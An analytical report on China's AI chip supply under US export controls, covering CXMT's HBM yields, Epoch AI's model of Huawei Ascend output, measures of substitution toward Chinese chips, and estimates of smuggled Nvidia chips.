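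CXMT's record on such dates is mixed. In October 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that the company aimed to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. By April 2026 Korean media doubted the HBM3 date, according to Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. Kim's August article in the Korean outlet Edaily blamed the delay on low yields and trouble with the vertical connections through the stack. At the end of that month, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities. The Investor added that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it.

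CXMT thus appears to be late with HBM3 and early with HBM3E. However, one of Reuters' sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3, so the label may overstate its performance. The product will also probably cost more than comparable foreign memory. Wang and colleagues had predicted in June that CXMT might skip HBM3 because its customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

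CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary memory is so scarce that the company's operating margin reached about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and a wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues note that the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM, but they expect government pressure to push the company towards it. They estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. A shift faster than this would be an early sign that Beijing had put chips for AI ahead of CXMT's profits.

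### Who publishes yields, and why they may shade them

Manufacturers rarely disclose yields, and when they do, they choose the most favourable definition. In July 2026 the South Korean newspaper Financial News obtained a yield figure of over 70% that Samsung's chief technology officer had given in an internal briefing (*Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%*, 2026). The figure came from reliability tests on a product still in development, so it can't be compared with a yield from mass production. Samsung also had an interest in a high figure, because it competes with SK Hynix for Nvidia's orders. A Chinese company can win customers and investors by reporting a high yield, but both the company and Beijing have a reason to hide progress.

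Reuters' sources are anonymous, and readers can't tell whether they work for CXMT, a customer or a competitor. The range they gave is plausible, since it matches the SemiAnalysis model from four months earlier. It also fits a view Zakaria reported in late 2025 that CXMT's HBM3 yield would probably not pass 40 per cent before the second half of 2026. But people in a small industry read the same newsletters, so an insider's guess may be partly based on an analyst's published estimate.

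Analysts also have interests. SemiAnalysis sells its models to investors, and Patel and colleagues argue for tighter controls on HBM. Korean media write for readers who care about the lead of Samsung and SK Hynix, which may encourage both reassuring and alarming coverage. These interests don't make their numbers wrong, but an analyst should look for figures that go against the publisher's interest. Because Patel and colleagues favor controls, their report that SMIC has enough capacity to make millions of Ascend dies deserves more weight than the same claim from Huawei.

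Even for ordinary memory, published yields differ widely. Wccftech, a hardware news site, cites a claim of about 80 per cent for CXMT's DDR5, the standard memory in new computers. A Korean article reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* puts CXMT's yield at 52 per cent, against 90 per cent for its three main rivals. Both are weak sources, and they may be describing different products or different stages of production. Since these figures differ by 28 points for a product that CXMT sells by the million, any single figure for its HBM warrants caution.

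### Foreign dies and memory inside Ascend chips

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC for its Ascend chips, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. In September 2025 they expected this stock to run out within nine months.

China's stock of foreign HBM was larger relative to need. Patel and colleagues put it at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 HBM rule and its compliance date. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stock would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. The month's delay gave Chinese firms enough memory for almost 900,000 of these, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

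Epoch calculates that Huawei had 36 million gigabytes of memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, and that 80 per cent of the memory survived packaging. That gives 133 million gigabytes, of which Huawei had already used 97 million in about 300,000 older 910B chips and 610,000 910Cs.

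This estimate is very sensitive to the share of stacks that Huawei received. Huawei could make only 150,000 more chips if it received 70 per cent of them, but 410,000 if it received 90 per cent. Estimates of a stockpile's last months are generally this sensitive, because they are a small difference between two large numbers. A forecast of when the stock will run out and Huawei's output will fall could therefore be wrong by several months.

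### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

Epoch's model estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, assigns it to compatible Ascend chips, and converts those chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e column below counts each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
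| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

Over the same year, Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's range. The gap is about 25-fold because Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance.

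Half of the chips have no HBM. The 950PR probably uses a relative of LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Huawei designed the chip for the stage when a model reads the prompt, which needs a lot of processing but less memory speed. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. On Epoch's numbers, the prediction holds for the 750,000 chips Huawei makes with HBM but misses the 750,000 it makes without. The scarcest input caps the output of a given design, but a company under pressure can change the design, so analysts should count chips with and without HBM separately.

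As Epoch stresses, the smuggling rows are the weakest part of the model. Epoch took the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors suspected of sending HBM to China, counted everything above their usual level as revenue from smuggling, and divided by an assumed $15 per gigabyte. Some of that revenue may have come from legitimate sales. The estimate of 750,000 950PRs also rests on a news report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this isn't independent confirmation if both reports are based on Huawei's own plans.

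Epoch also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, the case that matters most for judging whether American leverage is eroding irreversibly. This excludes stockpiled and smuggled memory, as well as chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM and assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of the output in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as rivals such as Cambricon take more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, adds a tenth as much as CXMT. On these assumptions, Huawei's output reaches about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even including chips made with the HBM that goes to other Chinese designers, the total is far below a tenth of what the United States is likely to add that year.

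The timing assumptions matter as much as the yield. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's wafer counts only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. By a rough calculation, 30,000 wafers a month would make about 460,000 eight-layer stacks if each wafer holds about 500 memory dies and CXMT's yields are as Wang and colleagues assume. That is enough for 115,000 Ascend 950DTs a month at four stacks each. Huawei's 75 per cent share would come to about a million chips over a full year. Reducing that to a quarter to account for timing gives about 260,000, close to Epoch's 240,000.

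Because Epoch takes its wafer counts from SemiAnalysis, the two organisations' forecasts shouldn't count as separate estimates when a question requires three independent ones.

### What faster growth in Chinese memory would change

Several sources give higher forecasts for Chinese memory than Epoch's main case. *CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026* (2026), a blog post written with an AI tool, puts CXMT's HBM capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of the year. The post is poor evidence, and its figure is hard to reconcile with the absence of volume production in November. Even doubling the supply of Chinese HBM in 2026 would add only about 120,000 H100e to Huawei's output, raising it from just under to just over 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

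The growth of the industry as a whole is a more serious reason for optimism about Chinese output. UBS expects Chinese companies to add 120,000 to 140,000 memory wafers a month in 2026, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Projections last October put CXMT alone at 290,000 to 300,000 wafers a month in 2026, and SemiAnalysis now expects about 350,000 by the end of the year. CXMT is therefore likely to beat earlier projections for ordinary memory in the same year that it fell behind on HBM3. It could convert some of this capacity to HBM later. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, if the company had the machines and the yields.

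A new line takes nine to twelve months to reach a meaningful yield, according to CRN Asia, and going from wafer to finished chip takes another five months, according to Epoch. A line that opens in December 2026 would therefore start to affect the supply of AI chips in the first half of 2028. This delay makes new HBM lines one of the more useful leading indicators, provided that outsiders can tell which lines are for HBM.

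Epoch's most generous case assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, against other analysts' estimates of up to 1.4 million, and devotes 30 per cent of them to HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch calls this a rough calculation, and it depends on guesses about an Ascend chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

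Epoch also tests a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers could supply. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. The memory alone would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers such a volume implausible. Together, these cases suggest that memory controls could weaken a great deal before Huawei came close to Nvidia. They are less informative about leverage over China's total computing power, since 11 million H100e would be about twelve times what Huawei makes now.

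Extra memory closes less of Huawei's computing gap with Nvidia each year because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch compares Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times Huawei's. In 2028, Nvidia's memory lead falls to 11 times as CXMT adds wafers and improves its yields, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so its total lead is still about 100 times. Measured by memory speed instead of processing speed, the gap shrinks from 71 times to 32.

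This forecast could change if Nvidia puts less memory on its 2028 flagship than it once planned, and Epoch's figure for that memory is a guess between widely different reports. It could also change because Huawei has sped up its plans since Epoch built the model. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch's September update, Somala and Bye (2026) report that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips, up from the fourfold improvement implied by its earlier plan. Part of the gain comes from calculating with lower-precision numbers, which AI models increasingly use, so its size depends on how an analyst counts. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

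If memory does become less scarce by 2028, SMIC's yield will become a more useful guide to Huawei's output and memory yield a less useful one. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably use SMIC's next process, which Epoch expects to increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. Huawei will have to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more dies per chip, and both need more wafers. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, going back to dies of 665 square millimetres would cut the yield from 30 per cent to 14 per cent, so SMIC would need fewer defects just to keep Huawei's output steady.

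## Measuring the shift to Chinese chips

A foundry with good yields reduces American leverage only if Chinese companies use its chips in place of foreign ones. Analysts measure this with a substitution rate, the Chinese share of the AI chips that buyers in China acquire:

Chinese chips ÷ (Chinese chips + foreign chips)

Analysts can measure the shift to Chinese chips by number, price or computing power, and can count either one year's purchases or everything already installed. Each choice gives a different answer, and news reports often don't specify which measure an estimate uses.

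### How the base changes the answer

Suppose that Chinese companies begin a year with 2 million H100e in their own data centres, a tenth of it from Chinese chips. During the year they buy 800,000 Chinese AI chips, which cost $14,000 and average 0.4 H100e each, and 200,000 smuggled Nvidia B200s, which cost $40,000 and provide 2.3 H100e each. They also rent 300,000 H100e abroad. All of these numbers are invented except the B200's 2.3 H100e.

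| What the analyst counts | Chinese | Foreign | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 800,000 | 200,000 | 80% |
| Money spent | $11.2 billion | $8.0 billion | 58% |
| Computing power bought (H100e) | 320,000 | 460,000 | 41% |
| Computing power bought or rented (H100e) | 320,000 | 760,000 | 30% |
| Computing power installed at year's end (H100e) | 520,000 | 2,260,000 | 19% |

The unit share is highest because it counts a small chip the same as a B200. The revenue share is useful for judging who will have money to develop the next generation. Computing power bought or rented is the best of the five for measuring leverage, since it covers everything Chinese firms gained that year. The installed share moves slowly. Even if no more foreign chips arrived, Chinese chips in this example would need more than five years to catch up with the foreign ones already installed.

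Another problem with estimates by vendor is that they classify chips by brand, so a Huawei chip with a TSMC-made processor and Korean memory counts as Chinese.

### The estimates for 2026

The most detailed figures come from IDC, a market research firm that counts units shipped. Reuters has seen two of its reports. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) gives the data for 2025, and *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) covers the first half of 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, and the investment bank Bernstein have published forecasts for the whole of 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June forecast, and *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports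 its August one. *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (TMTPost, 2025) reports Bernstein's forecast from December 2025.

| Source | Period | Base | Chinese share | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Units | 41% | Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% |
| IDC | January to June 2026 | Units | At least 47% | Nvidia 34% |
| TrendForce, June | 2026, forecast | AI servers, measure unclear | 79% | 21% |
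| TrendForce, August | 2026, forecast | High-end AI chips, measure unclear | 90% | About 10% |
| Bernstein | 2026, forecast | Unclear | About 80% | Nvidia 8%, AMD 12% |

The 47 per cent is the combined share of the five Chinese vendors that TechNode names: Huawei (28), Alibaba's T-Head (7), Cambricon (5), Baidu's Kunlunxin (4) and Hygon (3). TrendForce's 79 per cent includes 23 percentage points for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

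These firms disagree about 2025 as well as about future years. TrendForce puts the foreign share at 34 per cent and IDC puts it at 59 per cent. TMTPost reports Bernstein's figure for Nvidia's 2025 share as 54 per cent, while Tom's Hardware reports it as 40 per cent. Tom's Hardware also credits a table of 2025 shipments to TrendForce, but the numbers match IDC's and contradict TrendForce's 34 per cent. The table is probably mislabelled IDC data, so an analyst shouldn't count it as a second estimate.

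The biggest gap in the IDC report is that it does not break down Nvidia's shipments by model. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, notes that IDC did not specify whether they include top models such as the B200. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the half-year and Huawei 572,000. On Epoch's forecast for 2026, an average Ascend chip is worth about 0.6 H100e, so Huawei supplied roughly 340,000 H100e. If Nvidia's chips were all H20s, they came to about 100,000 H100e, and Huawei supplied 77 per cent of the two companies' computing power. If they were all B200s, they came to 1.6 million, and Huawei supplied 18 per cent.

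Neither extreme is likely. Nvidia sold very few H20s after April 2025, and 1.6 million H100e in six months would be more than IFP assumed Chinese buyers would smuggle in all of 2026. But the unit share is consistent with almost any conclusion about computing power. In May Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share in China was zero, presumably meaning the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sold there. IDC may also be counting weaker chips that need no licence, old stock and smuggled chips, in which case some of the 34 per cent is leakage.

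### Three causes of a rising share

Chinese chips can gain market share because Washington has banned sales of foreign chips, because Beijing discourages companies from buying them, or because buyers prefer Chinese ones. Only buyers' preference shows directly that leverage has gone, since a company that would choose Huawei anyway loses nothing when it can't buy from Nvidia.

A ban raises Chinese chips' share of the total even if Chinese factories make no more of them, because it reduces the number of foreign chips. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Even if every additional Huawei chip replaced an Nvidia one, about half of Nvidia's lost volume was either replaced by smaller suppliers or not replaced.

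Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases is harder to interpret. It may think Chinese chips are good enough, or it may accept a few years of worse computing in order to build an industry. In both cases, American denial isn't the cause of the lost computing power. But Beijing's pressure helps Huawei improve its chips, and companies that are now told to avoid Nvidia may come to prefer Chinese chips.

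### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The H20 and the H200 are the nearest thing to an experiment, because Washington blocked each chip and then permitted it.

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter it reported in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That quarter ended before the first licences came through, so the lack of sales is no evidence about demand. The company thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but it sold about $50 million. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, lists both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition as reasons large orders never arrived. The sales figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Washington may also have contributed, since in August it had still not published a regulation for its 15 per cent cut. A Chinese company could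 also have turned down the H20 because it could rent a much faster Nvidia chip abroad, rather than because it preferred a Chinese one.

H200 sales in China started slowly, and as late as August 2026 Nvidia's forecast assumed no data-centre computing revenue from the country. Yet in the quarter to 25 October it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 120,000 H200s, or about as many H100e. Huawei supplied around 170,000 H100e per quarter in the first half of the year. The H200, an older chip sold under awkward conditions and against Beijing's wishes, therefore added roughly 50 to 70 per cent as much computing power as Huawei's average quarterly output. Buyers who preferred Chinese chips would probably not have ordered that many.

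Even so, the sales made up only about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, whereas China brought in 26 per cent of the company's revenue before the controls. It's also unclear how many of the chips Chinese companies are using, given the reported stockpile in Hong Kong.

Nvidia itself halted H200 sales to China in November. It gave no reason, but the circumstances suggest one. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, and BIS had just published its remote-access rule. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes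 the committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". If H200 sales to China fall to zero in the current quarter, that will not be evidence that Chinese demand has disappeared.

### Signs that tell the causes apart

| Sign | If Washington's ban is the cause | If Beijing's pressure is the cause | If buyers prefer Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
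| Orders when Washington permits sales | Jump | Jump only once Beijing also agrees | Stay low even when both agree |
| Price of Chinese chips per H100e | Above the price of a legal foreign chip | Above it | Above it only if the chips are better in other ways |
| Late deliveries | Buyers look for foreign chips | Buyers turn to other Chinese suppliers | Buyers wait |
| Use | Inference moves first | State-funded data centres move first | Training moves too |
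| Software | Developers write for Nvidia first | Developers add a Chinese version to satisfy officials | Developers write for Chinese chips first |

On 10 September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier, and that Cambricon had raised the quoted price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Since January, the Ascend 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the older 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The report relies on three unnamed people. Cambricon denied planning an increase and said it had sent no price notices, according to 0dev's *Cambricon Denies Rumors of 20–30% Price Increase on AI Processors*, a post on an obscure website. The denial doesn't quite contradict Reuters, which described informal quotes for a chip that Cambricon hasn't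 launched.

Reuters attributes the higher prices to the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers buy on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere, though stronger demand could also raise prices. Both 950 models are rated at about 0.5 H100e, so at the September prices an H100e costs about $24,000 on the 950PR, which has the slower memory, and about $75,000 on the 950DT. An H200 would have to cost $75,000 to match the 950DT's price per H100e, far more than legal buyers pay. Huawei could hardly charge so much if its customers were free to buy from Nvidia. The price rise therefore suggests that American leverage is holding and that the HBM controls provide part of it.

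**Deliveries.** Gao's *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (2025) reported that US sanctions had made it hard for Huawei to deliver its 910C for much of 2025. Supply was still short a year later. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, doubled its shipments to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to 100,000 chips in 2026. It also gave ByteDance some chips it had set aside for its own use. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (TrendForce, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs*, 2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

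When suppliers ration chips like this, shipments measure factory output rather than demand. Each new memory production line would then raise the Chinese share even if no buyer changed its mind about Nvidia. Popular products can also sell out, so an analyst needs to know what customers do when they can't get enough chips. ByteDance's extra order from Iluvatar looks like a response to difficulty getting Nvidia chips, though it could also reflect pressure from Beijing.

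Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, moves to Chinese chips before training does because it splits into many small jobs, and a slow or faulty chip spoils only a few of them. In training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so weaknesses in any chip or in the connections between them hold up the rest. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li 2026) describes a market already split this way in July, and DeepSeek reportedly wants its Ascend chips mainly for inference. It would be a strong sign of preference for Chinese chips if a leading Chinese laboratory trained its best model on them when it had enough Nvidia chips to do the job.

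Purchases by state-funded buyers are poor evidence of preference in either use. Pan and Chen report that many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 were under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". An analyst who can separate these centres from private companies should give more weight to the companies' purchases, because companies lose money if they choose badly.

AI programs run on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has developed since the 2000s. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Most researchers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each operation to a library written for the particular chip. For inference, an engineer can often move a model from CUDA to CANN by replacing the operations that CANN lacks and checking that the answers still match. Moving training also requires new code to coordinate the chips, and some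 errors show up only after days of running. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Ported software is probably the earliest sign of lasting substitution. Once a company has paid to port its software, its next Ascend order is cheaper, even if Nvidia returns to the market. But counting the models that run on CANN exaggerates the shift, because a laboratory can publish an Ascend version to please officials while still running its own service on Nvidia chips. It would be more useful to track which version the laboratory releases first and which it keeps improving.

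Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* quotes a report by Orient Securities, a Chinese broker, which argues that developers now actively seek domestic chips rather than turning to them only out of necessity. The report's evidence is what developers said after the remote-access rule, so it mostly shows them responding to a ban. The broker also considers training on Chinese chips a major challenge, and it published the report during a rally in Chinese chip shares.

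### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Huang argues that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. He told AP, for *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and he has often complained that American policy forced the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. In this view, buyers who can't have Nvidia chips pay for Huawei's research and help fix its software, and by the time Washington relents, Beijing has no reason to let Nvidia back in. That is roughly what happened with the H200. Huang has an obvious interest, since Nvidia would have earned a great deal from unrestricted sales, but Rhodium Group, which doesn't sell chips, makes a similar argument about protected home markets.

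Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and a year later published Made in China 2025, a plan with targets for replacing foreign components. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the first rule on AI chips. Supporters also point out that the promised surge in Chinese chips hasn't arrived, since Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

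The timing partly supports both sides. Chinese designers started early, without any help from the AI chip rules. But if Huang's 95 per cent is even roughly right, eight years of industrial policy had persuaded few Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and customers came only after the controls. The controls seem to have changed demand much more than they changed Beijing's intentions.

A ban on Nvidia's processors sends customers to Huawei, but the rules on HBM and chipmaking machines also limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. When supply can't grow, extra demand mainly raises prices. Higher prices would normally help Huawei by funding research and new factories. According to Reuters, though, much of the September price increase goes to grey-market memory sellers, so it helps Chinese self-reliance less than a price increase normally would.

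Huang would have the stronger case if Chinese output grew faster after a new control than forecasters had expected before it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 provides a test, because Wang and colleagues had already forecast that CXMT would make 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027. If Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and CXMT then reaches 80,000, the rule probably helped CXMT grow. If CXMT stays near 55,000 while Ascend prices climb, the extra demand hasn't produced more chips.

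CXMT could also speed up because Beijing ordered it to, for reasons unrelated to the rule. The source of its funding would help distinguish these explanations. Advance payments from ByteDance or Alibaba would support Huang's argument that denied customers finance the Chinese industry, while subsidies Beijing had planned before November would support his critics.

A second test would require both governments to allow H200 sales for a year or more, so that private Chinese companies could choose freely. If their Ascend orders then held up without Huawei having to cut its prices, the United States would have lost its leverage over chips of that class, whatever had caused the shift. Nvidia's halt and Beijing's import restrictions make this test unlikely in 2027.

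## Estimating how many restricted chips China gets

Some of the Nvidia chips that market researchers count in China are there in violation of US law. The US government has not published an estimate of how many, so outside analysts infer the number by scaling up known cases, multiplying the number of sellers in China by how many chips each one sells, or looking for servers that appear in one country's customs records but not in another's.

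The most complete estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines known smuggling cases with a count of sellers. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but a third of what was inside China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

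### Scaling up known cases

If investigators find a quarter of smuggled chips, the total is four times what they have found. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips, or 111,000 H100e.

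Epoch discounts these allegations, most of which no court has tested. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off about a fifth for false or exaggerated reports. Using the midpoint of each range leaves about 153,000 H100e, and

total smuggled = credible known cases ÷ detection rate

where the detection rate is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light.

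| Detection rate | Calculation | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 153,000 ÷ 0.80 | 190,000 |

Epoch's own calculation draws each input at random many times instead of using midpoints. It gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. The evidence for the central rate of 25 per cent is thin. Epoch based it partly on its estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than most illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. A note in the report gives the upper limit of the detection rate as 60 per cent instead of 80, which would raise the bottom row to about 255,000 and leave the other two rows unchanged.

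A single new case can raise the estimate sharply. At a fixed detection rate of 25 per cent, a newly discovered case of 50,000 H100e adds 200,000 to the total. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public. But a new case may also mean that investigators have become better at finding chips. If known cases rise from 153,000 to 203,000 H100e because the detection rate has risen from 25 to 33 per cent, the total is about the same.

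One disputed case, Megaspeed, could change the estimate substantially. The middle row of the table falls to about 435,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told US officials it visited eight data-centre operators, two of which denied holding any Megaspeed servers. It also cites a report by The Information that a single intermediary linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch's whole database contains about 157,000 chips, though nobody knows how many chips are counted in both figures.

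Some allegations can be checked against electricity capacity, without a detection rate. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The company therefore seems unlikely to have been using them itself.

### Counting sellers

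China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock restricted chips, and *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors. For that year, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers with a volume of 204 to 12,000 chips each, based on CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

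The logarithmic midpoint of these ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 146,000. The sellers would have sold fewer than 8,000 chips at the low end of both ranges and 1.8 million at the high end. For 2025 Epoch widened the range of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for larger sellers from April to July, when the US government was blocking the H20 and the *Financial Times* found a reseller that had sold almost $400 million of chips. Its estimate for both years combined is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

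This method can miss large companies that buy through their own intermediaries instead of shops. It can also count chips twice when one broker sells them to another or several advertise the same shipment. CNAS searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

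### How far the estimates agree

Epoch combined its two results by repeatedly taking a random value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the result from known cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the result from counting sellers, because both distributions have a long tail of high values and a high value from either one pulls up the average. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods make independent errors. Both rely on some of the same press reports and probably include some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

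| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, in chips | 140,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, in H100e | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, in chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
| Epoch AI, in H100e | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's totals exceed the sum of the two years because medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly. ChinaTalk's total is about 210,000 H100e lower than Epoch's, mostly because Epoch thinks that smugglers moved more chips in 2025 and that about half of them were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each equivalent to more than two H100s. CNAS's range for 2024 alone is about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

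The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled 2025 in a similar way, and Epoch built its count of sellers on the CNAS model. The three therefore amount to one independent estimate, or at most two.

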